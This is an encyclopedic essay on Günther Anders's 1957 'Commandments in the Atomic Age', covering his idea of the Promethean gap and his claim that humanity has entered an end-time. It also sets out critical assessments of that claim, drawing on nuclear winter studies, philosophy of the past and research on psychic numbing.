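# Günther Anders's "Commandments in the Atomic Age" and the ethics of the end-time

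## Anders and his writings on the bomb

"Commandments in the Atomic Age" is a short essay that the German philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) published in a newspaper in July 1957. It lists moral rules, addressed to an ordinary "you", for living in a world with nuclear weapons. Anders held that the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 began an end-time, an age in which humanity can destroy itself at any moment. The essay is his most compact statement of what people owe one another in that condition. Much of the reasoning behind it is in a long chapter on the bomb that he had published the year before, and he kept returning to the subject until after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident.

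### Life

Anders was the son of two psychologists, Clara and William Stern, and grew up as Günther Stern in Breslau, now Wrocław, Poland. Mosshammer's Vienna thesis, *Der Begriff der Geschichte bei Günther Anders* (2012), traces his path from there to Heidegger's seminar in Marburg and his first marriage, to Hannah Arendt. His teachers also included Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. According to Dawsey's *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (2026), he began using the pen name Anders, which means "different", around 1930. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933 he fled to Paris, and three years later to the United States. Pollmann's *The Second Death* (2024) recounts that he could publish little there and lived on odd jobs, including work on an assembly line and in Hollywood film studios. He returned to Europe in 1950 and settled in Vienna, though Pollmann also gives the year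 as 1952. He held no academic post. The website Political Theology describes him as a journalist who wrote philosophy on the side.

Anders heard the news of Hiroshima on the radio in America, and for years he could not write about it. In a 1982 introduction, which the website Aphelis quotes in French translation, he recalled that he made a first, unsteady attempt only in 1952 or 1953. He wrote little more than a confession that he, like everybody else, was unable to imagine what "we" had produced. A few days later it struck him that this inability was itself the danger, and that Hiroshima could happen again because people can make more than they can imagine.

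The idea is older than the bomb, so that story, told thirty years afterwards, is too tidy. Pollmann quotes a 1944 diary entry on the murders in the German camps, in which Anders already complained that perception is too short-sighted for the havoc people can wreak. Anders did not publish the entry until 1979. Mosshammer dates the first conception of Anders's thesis about the end of history to the late 1940s. It seems that the camps prompted the idea and Hiroshima later supplied its extreme case.

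### The Promethean gap and apocalypse blindness

Anders (1956) developed the thought fully in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, whose title means "the obsolescence of the human". One of the book's four essays is about the shame people feel before their own perfect machines, one about radio and television, one about Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and the last about the bomb. Anders called his method "occasional philosophy", a cross between metaphysics and journalism that starts from some disturbing piece of the present. He also warned readers that he exaggerated on purpose. He argued that some phenomena are invisible to the naked eye unless they are enlarged, and that a microscope exaggerates in the same way. His more drastic formulations should be read with that warning in mind.

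The central term of the book is the Promethean gap (in German *prometheisches Gefälle*, literally a slope or gradient). In the introduction, Anders defines it as the distance, widening day by day, between human beings and the world of their products. The bomb essay gives a more exact version. People have several faculties: they make things, think, imagine, feel, and answer for what they do. Each faculty has its own limit, beyond which it either stops working or no longer registers an increase. We can plan the destruction of a large city and carry it out without difficulty. When we try to imagine the result, we get a blurred picture of smoke, blood and rubble, and what we can feel or answer for is tiny even compared with that picture. Anders used rough figures, not measurements, to illustrate the proportion. We can murder thousands, picture perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent one at most.

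People can expand their capacity to make and think at will, but their imagination far less and their feeling hardly at all, so each technical advance widens the gap between these faculties. Anders called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who brought humans fire, and wrote that people are no longer equal to the "Prometheus in us".

Anders accepted some gap between the faculties, because they have different tasks in life and equal capacities would probably be a biological disadvantage. The gap becomes harmful when it grows so large that the faculties no longer refer to the same object. He gives the example of a bomber pilot. When an interviewer asked what he had been thinking about during his flight, the pilot said he could not stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

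Anders himself raised the objection that this gap is just the familiar difference between abstract thought, which ranges over many cases, and perception, which keeps to the one in front of it. He conceded a connection but replied that destroying a city is not a feat of abstraction, and that imagining the destroyed city, which people fail to do, is not an act of perception. He acknowledged a forerunner in Marxism, which had noticed that ideas lag behind economic conditions, but he considered that lag one case among several. He listed other gaps between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the machine and the human body that has to work beside it.

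When the product is the bomb, the result is apocalypse blindness. Dries and Walker (2023), in *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, a rereading of Anders's later collection on the subject, explain it as an umbrella term for the inability to grasp, in thought or feeling, a downfall of our own making. Anders wrote that people know what an atomic war would do, but they *only* know it, and that such knowledge is closer to ignorance than to comprehension. As evidence, he pointed out that in earlier centuries slight events or omens had been enough to set off waves of fear and hope about the end of the world. In the 1950s the end had become a real possibility and newspapers had printed Einstein's warning of general annihilation, yet hardly anybody reacted. The scientists were the exception, and Anders thought it unprecedented for apocalyptic fear to arise among the non-religious.

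Anders gave two causes for the blindness. The main one is the gap, which is part of the human constitution. The other is historical, since the belief in progress has taught modern people not to expect an end of any kind. Dries and Walker note that in later texts he added "apocalypse laziness" and "apocalypse indifference", by which he meant habituation, a lack of independent judgement, and politicians' playing down of the danger.

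The magazine *Dissent* printed an extract from the bomb essay in English in spring 1956, but the first complete English translation of the book, Christopher John Müller's *The Obsolescence of the Human*, did not appear until 2025. The book is highly regarded in Germany. An article in the political monthly Blätter (2025) credits it, more than any comparable work, with the idea that Hiroshima belongs beside Auschwitz and the Gulag as a symbol of the century's crimes.

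### The "Commandments" of 1957

The newspaper essay took shape during a dispute over West German rearmament. The government of Konrad Adenauer and his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the recently founded army, the Bundeswehr. According to the website SoPos, Adenauer told the press on 5 April 1957 that such weapons were merely a further development of artillery; according to the University of Göttingen, he called them "especially harmless weapons". A week later eighteen leading physicists contradicted him in public. The *Göttingen Declaration* (1957) began with facts "known to the experts" but, in the signatories' view, too little known to everyone else. The first was that a tactical atomic bomb is as destructive as a normal one. Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957), among them Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, announced that none of them would take part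 in making, testing or using atomic weapons, but promised to go on promoting the peaceful use of atomic energy.

The chancellor replied that the eighteen physicists were incompetent in questions of atomic armament and should not meddle, according to Anders's *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019), the Spanish edition of a text he wrote two years after the dispute. The German Physical Society (DPG), in *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), holds that the debate the physicists started did much to make the government drop its plan.

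The physicists' protest had been limited. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) observed that they had written without hysteria and had not tried to extend their objection to nuclear warfare as a whole. Anders did extend it that far. He also changed the grounds of the protest, because the physicists had spoken as experts and he denied that there were any experts on this matter.

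His "Gebote des Atomzeitalters" appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* three months after the declaration. The exact day is uncertain. According to Aphelis, Anders gave 14 July in a letter, while the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy gives the 13th. The 14th was a Sunday, so the Saturday edition of the 13th is more likely.

Anders, in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, the English version, does not number his rules. He strings them together as thoughts for the moment of waking ("Your first thought", "Your second thought", "Your next task"), and a reader can divide them in more than one way. In their order they run roughly as follows:

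1. Let your first thought on waking be "Atom".
2. Admit that we know not what we do, and widen your imagination until it can grasp what we do.
3. Widen your sense of time, so that the future counts as part of the present.
4. Have the courage to be afraid.
5. Treat the matter as our business, whoever claims to be more competent.
6. Deny that the bomb is a means.
7. Refuse any purely tactical discussion of it.
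8. Refuse the word "experiment" for the test explosions.
9. Have and use only those things whose built-in maxims could become your own.
10. Do not rest once the tests have stopped, or even once the last bomb is gone.
11. Resolve never to use the bomb, although using it will always be possible.

Anders says the ninth rule condenses all the postulates and prohibitions before it. Much of the list restates his 1956 essay as imperatives. In it, he had already denied that the bomb is a means, argued that the effects of nuclear tests cannot be confined to a laboratory, and called for exercises to stretch the imagination. The newspaper version leaves out most of the philosophy behind the rules, which is one reason it reads as sterner and more arbitrary than it is.

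Charlotte Zelka, Anders's third wife, translated the "Commandments" into English in 1959 so that he could send them to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission. Anders and Eatherly had just begun to correspond. Their letters, with the "Commandments" among them, came out in German in 1961 and in English as *Burning Conscience*.

### From Berlin to Chernobyl

By then Anders had become a public figure in the movement. The Social Democrats had launched a campaign called "Fight the Nuclear Death", and within months, by Pollmann's count, one and a half million West Germans protested against the arming of the Bundeswehr. Anders was somewhat uncomfortable in his role. In April 1958 he wrote to Arendt that as a "so-called nuclear moral expert" he was constantly supposed to deliver nothing but exclamation points.

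In February 1959 a student committee invited Anders to the Free University of Berlin for a two-day seminar on the moral problems of the atomic age. At the end the students asked for a paper they could go on discussing, and he gave them his "Theses for the Atomic Age". The journal *Berliner Hefte* printed them in 1960, and the *Massachusetts Review* published Zelka's English version in 1962. The "Theses" are easily confused with the earlier "Commandments", which share their subject and many of their ideas. The editor of the Spanish edition describes the "Commandments" as a moral warning and the "Theses" as a teaching text, which also draws on what Anders had seen and heard from survivors on a journey to Hiroshima in 1958. In the "Theses" Anders sets out the end-time claim in numbered steps before discussing any duty.

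Pollmann thinks Anders lost something as a thinker through the movement. The organised killing in the National Socialist camps was central to his account of the gap in his 1956 book. In Berlin, before a German audience and less than a year after a major trial of SS killers in Ulm, he mentioned it only in passing, and she finds the "Theses" simpler than the book for that reason. This is a fair description of the text, though one can reply that Anders wrote the "Theses" as a handout for debate and that the longer argument was already in print.

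In 1972 Anders collected his texts on the atomic situation, a mixture of essays, manifestos and lectures with one fable, in *Endzeit und Zeitenende* ("end-time and end of time"). The book came too late and failed, which Dries and Walker attribute chiefly to the political climate. The anti-nuclear movement of the 1950s and 1960s had died away, the Vietnam War had drawn attention from the bomb, and people who still feared for the planet were starting to worry about pollution, the subject of the Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth* that same year. Anders had also risked his standing with the student left in 1968 by answering Marx's statement that philosophers have only interpreted the world and that the point is to change it. Anders replied that it was at least as urgent to interpret the changes technology had already made in spite of everyone, a message the students did not welcome.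 The unwieldy title and gloomy tone also hurt the book. The essayist Jean Améry praised Anders in *Die Zeit* as the most lucid critic of the technical world, so reviewers were not to blame for the failure.

NATO revived interest in the book when it decided in December 1979 to station new American medium-range missiles in Western Europe unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. A mass peace movement formed against the plan. Two years after the decision, the publisher, C.H. Beck, reissued the volume with a new preface and a simpler title, *Die atomare Drohung* ("the atomic threat"), but otherwise unchanged. One reviewer reported that thousands had read Anders's theses at the Protestant church congress in Hamburg in 1981 and discussed them in working groups. Another, the psychologist Volker Beck, wrote to Anders that the peace movement had "finally" discovered his books. By 1986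 the reissue had been reprinted four times.

The sales behind this revival were modest. The publisher can no longer establish exact figures, but Dries and Walker give a first printing of 3,300 copies in 1972, just over 13,000 sold by the end of the 1980s and more than 17,000 to date. Even if the first printing sold out, the reissue must account for about three quarters of the copies sold by 1990, and the three decades since have added only some 4,000. That is respectable for philosophy but small for a mass protest movement. Sales figures don't capture copies passed from hand to hand or theses read aloud in a working group, though, and Dries and Walker leave the extent of Anders's influence to future research. French and Japanese translations followed in 2006–07 and 2016. Only single texts from the volume exist in English, among them the "Theses", which a 2014 collection on his life and work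 reprinted.

Anders's last major statement on the subject came a few weeks after the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. He sent ten theses as a greeting to a Cologne congress of physicians against nuclear war, and the Berlin daily *die tageszeitung* printed them on 10 June. He now wrote that peace was only the continuation of war by other means, and he rejected any distinction between the military and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The Göttingen physicists had relied on that distinction in 1957, when they refused to build bombs but offered to help with reactors. At the end of 1986 Anders went further and defended violence against those who profit from the nuclear industry, and even close allies refused to follow him in this.

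## The claim that the end-time has begun and cannot be left

The duties Anders lists depend on his claim that the age that began at Hiroshima is the last one, and would be the last even if it went on for ever. His reason, given at the start of the 1959 "Theses", is that the possibility of self-extinction sets this age apart from all earlier ones, and that only extinction itself could remove that possibility. He supplies other steps of the argument elsewhere.

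1. Since 1945 people have been able to destroy humanity.
2. They cannot lose this ability, because the knowledge of how to build the weapons would outlast every weapon.
3. So no later age can be free of the possibility of self-destruction.
4. An age ends only when the thing that defines it ends. So this age is the last, however long it lasts.

Anders distinguished the end-time, in which destruction is possible, from the end of time, which is the destruction itself, so the word "last" is not a forecast. In *Ten theses on Chernobyl*, the English version of his 1986 greeting to the physicians' congress, Anders (2014) addresses the audience as contemporaries of the end-time and says their duty is to avoid becoming contemporaries of the end of time. Brewer (2026), in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, points out the paradox that the bomb was a historical novelty that put an end to historical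 novelty.

Anders called the time that remains a *Frist*, an ordinary German word for a period with a deadline. English translators have used "respite", "period" and "grace period". He compared it to a ride on a sleigh racing towards an abyss, whose passengers are in a catastrophe before they go over the edge. In such a period, he thought, the old moral question "How should we live?" gives way to "Will we live?" Since no better age can replace this one, people can only prolong it, and he called this task making the end-time endless. *Zur Kritik der Endzeiterzählung* (Amlinger, Assmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes the German phrase, *Endzeit endlos zu machen*, from his collected texts on the bomb. The Spanish edition of the "Theses" mistranslates it as a call for an endless *end of time*, which is what he wanted to prevent.

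### An apocalypse without a kingdom

Older expectations of the end included something that would come after it. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, a text translated from the 1972 collection, Anders (2019) calls the end that now threatens a "naked apocalypse", a downfall with nothing after it. He thought almost nobody was equipped to conceive of it. Believers in progress had the reverse idea, a kingdom without an apocalypse, in which the world improves by itself without upheaval. Revolutionaries kept both parts of the Christian scheme, with the revolution as the apocalypse and the classless society as the kingdom. Even the nihilists of the nineteenth century wanted to annihilate only God and the accepted values, and never doubted that the world would continue to exist.

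Anders's closest model for the present was the generation of the apostle Paul. Jesus had told his disciples that the Son of Man would come before they had gone through the cities of Israel, but he had not come, and believers had to explain why the world was still there. They answered that they were living in a *Frist* between the Crucifixion and the Second Coming, and that Satan had to have his last triumph first, so the delay was a sign that the end was on its way. Anders saw himself as facing the same task in his own day. He too had to convince people who scorned him that they lived in no ordinary epoch, and to stop them from taking "not yet" to mean "never".

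Most of the differences Anders lists make the modern case worse. The first Christians expected an end that human guilt would bring about indirectly, as a punishment, whereas people now manufacture the end themselves. The Christian message was the glad news that the future had already begun, while the new message is that "futurelessness" has begun. Paul consoled people because the end had not come, but Anders wanted to use the knowledge of living in an end-time to prevent the end.

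This parallel is awkward for Anders because a reader may suspect him of doing what the Christians did, which was to treat the delay of the end as evidence for it. No number of years without a catastrophe seems to count against him either. He replied that the old threat was imaginary and that the new one is a plain technical fact. That is a good answer if the claim is only that a catastrophe is *possible*, because anyone can count the warheads, and the fact that a catastrophe hasn't happened doesn't make it impossible. But he also called it "even probable", and the years without one are relevant to that claim.

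Critics objected to Anders using theological words as metaphors for a situation that has nothing to do with religion. He replied that the theological use was, in hindsight, the metaphor. Before 1945, he wrote, no real threat to the world existed, however seriously the prophets meant what they said. "Apocalypse" and "end of the world" only now name something that can happen, so the modern use is the literal one. His argument goes too far, because Paul's generation meant the end of the world literally, and being mistaken about it did not make their words metaphors. Anders is more accurate when he calls the old apocalypse a "fiction". He needed to show only that he was using the words in earnest, and he can do so without claiming that earlier believers were speaking metaphorically.

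His statement that nobody expects a kingdom afterwards has dated more. Amlinger and colleagues argue that apocalypses without salvation belonged to the second half of the twentieth century, and that the political apocalypses of the twenty-first again promise an afterwards, though only for a few. Their examples include hedge-fund managers who build bunkers to sit out a climate collapse. As long as everyone expects the end to be total, prevention is the only acceptable policy, but people who expect to survive it have other options.

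### Could the arsenals kill everyone?

In *Reflections on the H Bomb*, published in *Dissent*, Anders wrote that the power to create out of nothing, once the mark of God, had given way to a power to reduce to nothing, which humans now hold. In the "Theses" he wrote that from 6 August 1945 people could turn any place on the planet, and the planet itself, into a Hiroshima at any moment.

This was false in 1945. After bombing Hiroshima, the United States had one more bomb ready, which it dropped on Nagasaki three days later, and a third was days away. By 1957 the American arsenal had grown to some 5,500 warheads and the Soviet one to several hundred, and both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. A war could have killed hundreds of millions. But nobody could have shown then that it would kill everyone, since the main global danger under discussion was fallout, which weakens with distance and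 time.

The stronger case for extinction came in 1983, when American scientists described nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Harvests would fail even in countries that no bomb had touched. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted about 12,200 warheads in the world in January 2025, far below the peak of some 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But as Dries and Walker note, the institute's 2024 yearbook reported that the number of operational weapons was rising again.

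In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They estimated that more than five billion people could starve within about two years. Yuning Shi and colleagues calculated in 2025 that the same amount of soot would cut the world's maize harvest by about 80%. Researchers disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated a smaller war in 2018 and found that much less soot rose high enough to last. A 2025 report by the US National Academies found serious gaps in knowledge at every stage between the fires and the food supply.

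Even the grimmest of these estimates leaves at least a billion people alive. Extinction would require something more, perhaps a general collapse followed by epidemics or another war. That could happen, but none of these studies shows that it would. The claim that people can now kill everyone therefore goes beyond the evidence, which supports only the weaker claim that nobody can rule it out.

The weaker claim that a war could destroy civilisation would not help Anders. Survivors would live in a later age, so this one would not be the last, and they would remember the past. He might say instead that people who know how to build one bomb can build enough to cause extinction. That is plausible, but then they could cause it only after a long construction programme, not "at any moment".

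### Can people lose the ability?

In the "Commandments", Anders argues that even if states stopped testing bombs, then stopped producing them, then scrapped every one, we would still "have" them because we know how to make them. In an age of mechanical reproduction, he says, the single object hardly matters compared with its type, or the blueprint of the type, and blueprints are as indestructible as Plato's ideas. Production could start again any day, so a world without bombs would have gained "hardly more than a respite". He addresses what could protect people in such a world in his rule about never using the bomb.

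The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned this picture in 1995, after interviewing American weapon designers. They argued that building a bomb takes much tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and cannot fully write down. If no one practised the craft for a generation, much of this knowledge would be lost when the last practitioners died, and in that sense people could *uninvent* nuclear weapons. This happened on a small scale in the 2000s, when the United States set out to refurbish one of its warheads and found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material used in it. Relearning the process took years.

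Anders could fairly have replied that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had no practitioners to learn from and still needed only about three years. Their successors would at least know that a bomb can work. The importance of tacit knowledge therefore weakens the blueprint argument but does not refute it.

However, the time needed to rebuild the weapons matters more than Anders allowed. In a thoroughly disarmed world, humanity could destroy itself only after a long effort that others would have a chance to notice and stop. Anders defines the end-time as an age in which we can destroy ourselves *at any moment*. By that definition, disarmament on this scale would interrupt the end-time, and the interruption could last as long as people stayed vigilant.

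Anders does not consider that the knowledge might perish in a catastrophe that spared some people but not their industry. Robert Bellafiore grants this exception in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (2026), but observes that this is the catastrophe we need to prevent. The essay, also published in Compact, extends the claim to artificial intelligence, which it treats as another invention that nobody can unlearn.

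The other way out is to make people less vulnerable, since whether a weapon can kill everyone depends partly on how exposed they are. Large food stores, crops that grow in the cold or settlements beyond the reach of any war could in principle make extinction by nuclear weapons impossible, even if every blueprint survived. This may be a remote prospect, but it still counts against Anders's conclusion, which covers all future time.

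### From "always possible" to "will happen"

Even if Anders is right that the possibility of catastrophe never goes away, it does not follow that the catastrophe must come. He writes that people may manage to delay the end again and again, although even then "only today would be guaranteed, never tomorrow". His image of a sleigh that nobody can stop is less careful, because it suggests that the catastrophe is inevitable.

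The chance of surviving several periods in a row is the product of the chances of surviving each one. In an invented example that is not in Anders, the risk stays at 1% a year, so the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The table compares this with two cases in which the risk falls.

| Risk of extinction | Chance of surviving a century | Chance of surviving a millennium | Chance of surviving for ever |
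|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 10% in the first decade, then half as much in each decade as in the one before | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% in the first decade, 10%/2 in the second, 10%/3 in the third, and so on | 74% | 59% | 0 |

All three cases meet Anders's description, since the risk never reaches zero. Yet when the risk halves every decade, humanity has about four chances in five of lasting for ever. Humanity can last for ever only if the risks add up to a finite total, and risks of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on never add up to more than 20%. In the last row the risk also shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit, and the probability of lasting for ever is zero.

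So "always possible" does not imply "will happen". The table also shows a weakness in Anders's advice. He wrote that only "daily repeated acts" can hold off the danger, but if each day's effort only keeps the risk where it was, those acts lead to the outcome in the first row. To make the end-time endless, people would have to reduce the risk quickly.

They might then wonder whether they were still in an end-time. After a century of halving, the risk of extinction in the next decade is about one in ten thousand. Extinction is still possible, as it always has been because a large enough asteroid could strike, but it is hard to see why such a small risk should define an age.

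Humanity's survival so far is a little evidence about how large the risk is. Anders mocked contemporaries who argued that humanity had passed the exam by living with the bomb through the most dangerous period. At a steady risk of 10% a year, humanity would have had about one chance in five thousand of surviving from 1945 to 2026, so a risk that high is hard to believe. At 1% a year the chance is 44%, so survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. Some philosophers would discount even this evidence, because nobody would be here to consider it if humanity had not survived.

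### The second death

Anders thought that extinction would also destroy the past. In a text of 1946, set in a New York hospital ward, he wrote that the lightning would strike into the remotest past and burn Abraham and Hesiod to ashes along with the patients. In the "Commandments" he argues that where nobody remembers, nothing is left to remember, so the past will be "as though it had never been". The future will never exist, and since nobody will be there to tell the two kinds of nothingness apart, they will become one. The "Theses" describe this as a second and final death of our ancestors. Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, quotes the version in the 1956 book, where Anders asks of a past that nobody remembers, "how would that differ from that which never has been?"

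Most people would reply that the unremembered past still differs in having happened. Anders's step from "nobody could tell the difference" to "there is no difference" looks invalid. Somebody was the first person to cross a certain river, and it is still true that she crossed it, although no one has known her name for thousands of years. Aristotle quotes the poet Agathon as saying that even a god cannot undo what has been done. On this view, truths about the past don't depend on anyone knowing them, so the last human death would leave them all unchanged. Anders's own wording also suggests this. He imagines the inscription "Nothing will have been" on the door in front of us and "Time was an episode" behind it, and an episode is something that took place.

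A few philosophers have held views that might help Anders. In a 1922 lecture, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz suggested that past events cease to be real once their last effects have ended, and he found this comforting with regard to suffering and guilt. Michael Dummett, in "The Reality of the Past" (1969), explored the idea that a statement about the past can be true only if some evidence or memory could confirm it. Neither view fully supports Anders. Ruins, bones and a layer of plutonium in the sediment would remain as effects of human history long after the last human being had died. And if the past did depend on living memory, nearly everyone who ever lived would already have died a second time, even without a nuclear war.

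Anders often hedges with "as though", and he once apologizes for the word "de-ontologized". In 1986 he said without hedging that we and our ancestors "will finally never have existed". The claim is more convincing as one about loss. The dead depend on the living to mourn them, finish their work and put right what others did to them. Anders called the world after an atomic war a graveyard without mourners, which is accurate whatever one thinks about the reality of the past. The argument that this is the last age does not depend on the second death, which affects only how much would be lost.

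### Catastrophes already under way

Other critics are less concerned with whether Anders's claim is true than with how it affects people who believe it. The French philosopher Michaël Foessel attacked apocalyptic reasoning in a book that Dries and Walker list among the critical readings of Anders. *L'apocalypse qui vient* (2013), in La Vie des idées, sets out the charge that such thinking lets the future overwhelm the present, and that it leaves history no open future because experts announce the catastrophe as certain. The second part fits Anders badly, because he insisted that the end was avoidable and rejected every claim to expertise about it. The first part applies to him, since he asked people to begin each day by thinking of the bomb.

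The philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro point out that for the indigenous peoples of the Americas the end of the world came five centuries ago. Dries and Walker cite them for the objection that anyone who fixates on a final atomic catastrophe will overlook countless apocalypses that have already happened or are happening now. Amlinger and colleagues report a sharper version from the climate debate. It holds that talk of one global end hides how unequally floods and droughts affect people, and that when such talk comes from people in safe and powerful positions, it helps them keep their power.

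Anders anticipated some of this criticism. According to Dries and Walker, he recognised that from the standpoint of the global South the end of the world could look like a luxury problem. But he also warned against regarding the end as something "continually happening", because people would then find it less frightening. He had a reason to treat the final catastrophe separately, because when one people's world ends, others survive who can remember it and accuse those responsible, and after extinction nobody can. This difference justifies giving extinction its own category, but his critics are right that it does not justify giving extinction all the attention.

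Climate change is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a respite. *Denken in der Endzeit* (2024) applies Anders's end-time to a planet that is irretrievably losing its habitability, and an essay in the arts journal The Brooklyn Rail tries replacing "atom" with "climate" in his texts. The substitution works only up to a point, as the essay acknowledges. Nuclear war is an act, and people have prevented it completely on any day when nobody commits it. Warming builds up from what people do every day, so they cannot prevent it by abstaining from a single act, and some of the harm has already occurred.

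The philosopher Guillaume Paoli, whom Dries and Walker quote, concludes that prolonging the respite is not enough in the case of the climate, and that people also have to care about the shape it takes. This is the best correction to Anders in the later literature, and it applies to the bomb as well. Anders had replaced the question of how we should live with the question of whether we shall live at all. Paoli brings back the first question, because people could survive in the end-time indefinitely and still be miserable.

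## The duties to imagine, to fear and to speak

Anders believed that people could prolong the respite only if they grasped what they were able to do, so his duties begin with imagination. In the "Commandments", he argues that earlier generations took it for granted that they could imagine more than they could do, and that the Promethean gap has reversed this. In the "Theses", he called his contemporaries inverted utopians because, unlike ordinary utopians, who cannot make what they imagine, they were unable to imagine the things they made.

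Anders thought people usually hold back from an act because they picture it and recoil. Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when it is too small to produce a reaction. Anders used "supraliminal" for a stimulus too large to produce any reaction or inhibition. The deaths of a hundred thousand people are supraliminal, so he concluded that killing them by pressing a button is far easier than killing one person.

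We therefore have a duty to stretch our moral imagination, and our feelings with it, until they can take in what we do. This is harder than ordinary mourning, in which we imagine someone we love missing from a world that goes on. Here we have to imagine the human world itself missing. The senses are too short-sighted to help, and Anders mocked people who trust only what they see for hiding in an "ivory tower of perception".

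Anders seems to demand the impossible, since he also held that people can hardly enlarge their feelings. He accepted that the effort might make no progress, but thought each failure would still be useful as a warning against starting anything whose effects exceed what people can fear. On this reading, the exercise is a test. Someone who tries and fails to picture the outcome of an act has a reason not to do it, even if their feelings have not grown. The test has to be restricted to harm, as Anders's mention of fear suggests. Nobody can picture the millions of people saved by the eradication of smallpox, but that was no reason to stop vaccinating.

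### Does feeling keep pace with numbers?

Anders offered no evidence for his estimate that people can picture perhaps ten deaths and repent one, but psychologists have since studied a similar limit. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) asked why people who go to great lengths to help a single victim have repeatedly ignored genocide. He attributed this to "psychic numbing", a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used to describe survivors of Hiroshima.

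Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, tested whether the numbing begins as early as the second victim. They showed 208 Swedish students a photograph and description of a girl threatened with starvation, a boy in the same position, or both, and asked how much of 70 kronor they would give. The students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the two together. When 168 other students gave real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5 kronor, a difference that is statistically significant only if one ignores the possibility of a rise. In another experiment, the researchers also recorded activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling. Both this activity and the gifts declined as the number of children went from one to two to eight. The decline reversed when the researchers described several children as a single unit.

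Larger studies have cast doubt on such effects. A well-known 2007 experiment reported that people give more to a named child than to statistical victims. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Maier and colleagues repeated it in 2024 and found no effect. Another team asked 1,835 Americans to imagine giving part of $5 towards a drug that cost $500,000 and would save either one sick child or eight. The number of children made no difference to the gifts or to the distress and sympathy people reported.

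These results are evidence against the idea that compassion starts to fade at the second victim. They are less of a problem for Anders, whose argument requires only that feeling doesn't grow with the number of victims. People who feel the same about eight children as about one are a mild example of this. But none of the experiments involves anywhere near a hundred thousand deaths, and a hypothetical gift of a few dollars is a poor measure of what would restrain a bomber crew.

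It is also doubtful that people need the feeling to act well. A health ministry can use statistics to decide to buy millions of vaccines without anyone there grieving for each person at risk. But Anders's friend Robert Jungk pointed out in his foreword to *Burning Conscience*, by Eatherly and Anders (1962), that war planners count too, and had introduced the "megadeath" as a unit for a million atomic victims. Arithmetic without feeling can serve good or harmful ends, so Anders is right that it is no safeguard, though he has not shown that stretched feelings would be a better one.

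### The Hiroshima pilot

Anders looked for individuals who could make the atomic situation imaginable. In Japan in 1958, he visited Yaizu, the home of Aikichi Kuboyama, a fishing boat's radio operator who had died after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached the boat. *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True* (Costello, 2014) quotes his diary of the visit. More demonstrators had turned out in this small town than in Kyoto, and Anders wondered how to move "those cities in which no Kuboyamas have been born". The next spring he read about Claude Eatherly.

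Eatherly had flown the plane that checked the weather over Hiroshima. He reported that conditions were good, another crew dropped the bomb, and he returned to base without seeing the explosion. He left the air force in 1947. Over the next twelve years he attempted suicide twice, forged cheques, held up shops (sometimes leaving without the money) and spent long periods in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. An American news magazine quoted a psychiatrist who thought Eatherly was trying to punish himself for a "self-imagined wrong".

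Anders saw this as an example of a general change. In the "Theses" he argues that "working" and "triggering" have replaced action. The staff of Hitler's extermination camps thought they had done nothing because they had "only worked", and someone who presses a button does not even have the sense of effort that goes with work. In his first letter to Eatherly, in June 1959, he wrote that people can now take part, like screws in a machine, in acts whose effects they never see, and so become "guiltlessly guilty". He complained that the doctors were treating Eatherly's reaction to the deed when it was the deed that needed judging. Anders thought Eatherly's attempt to repent was bound to fail, because nobody could repent 200,000 deaths. But he thought the attempt consoled other people, because it proved that a man who had functioned as a screw could still keep his conscience awake. He contrasted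 Eatherly with Harry Truman, the president who had ordered the bombing, who at 75 had said his only regret was not marrying before his thirties.

Anders also suggested that Eatherly send a message to the people of Hiroshima. Eatherly's first reply did not mention the idea, as The Spectator (1962) noted. Anders then offered to send a telegram in Eatherly's name and supplied the text. That July, a group of young women disfigured by the bomb wrote to Eatherly that he, like them, was a victim of war.

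In 1964 the American journalist William Bradford Huie attacked the story in *The Hiroshima Pilot*. He had examined the military and medical records and interviewed Eatherly's family and friends. According to the review in Time's *Books* section, Huie found that Eatherly resented another crew receiving all the glory and had left the air force after cheating in an examination. His former wife said he slept soundly. The Spectator (1964) accepted that, as far as anyone could reasonably establish, Eatherly had never felt any serious guilt about the bombing.

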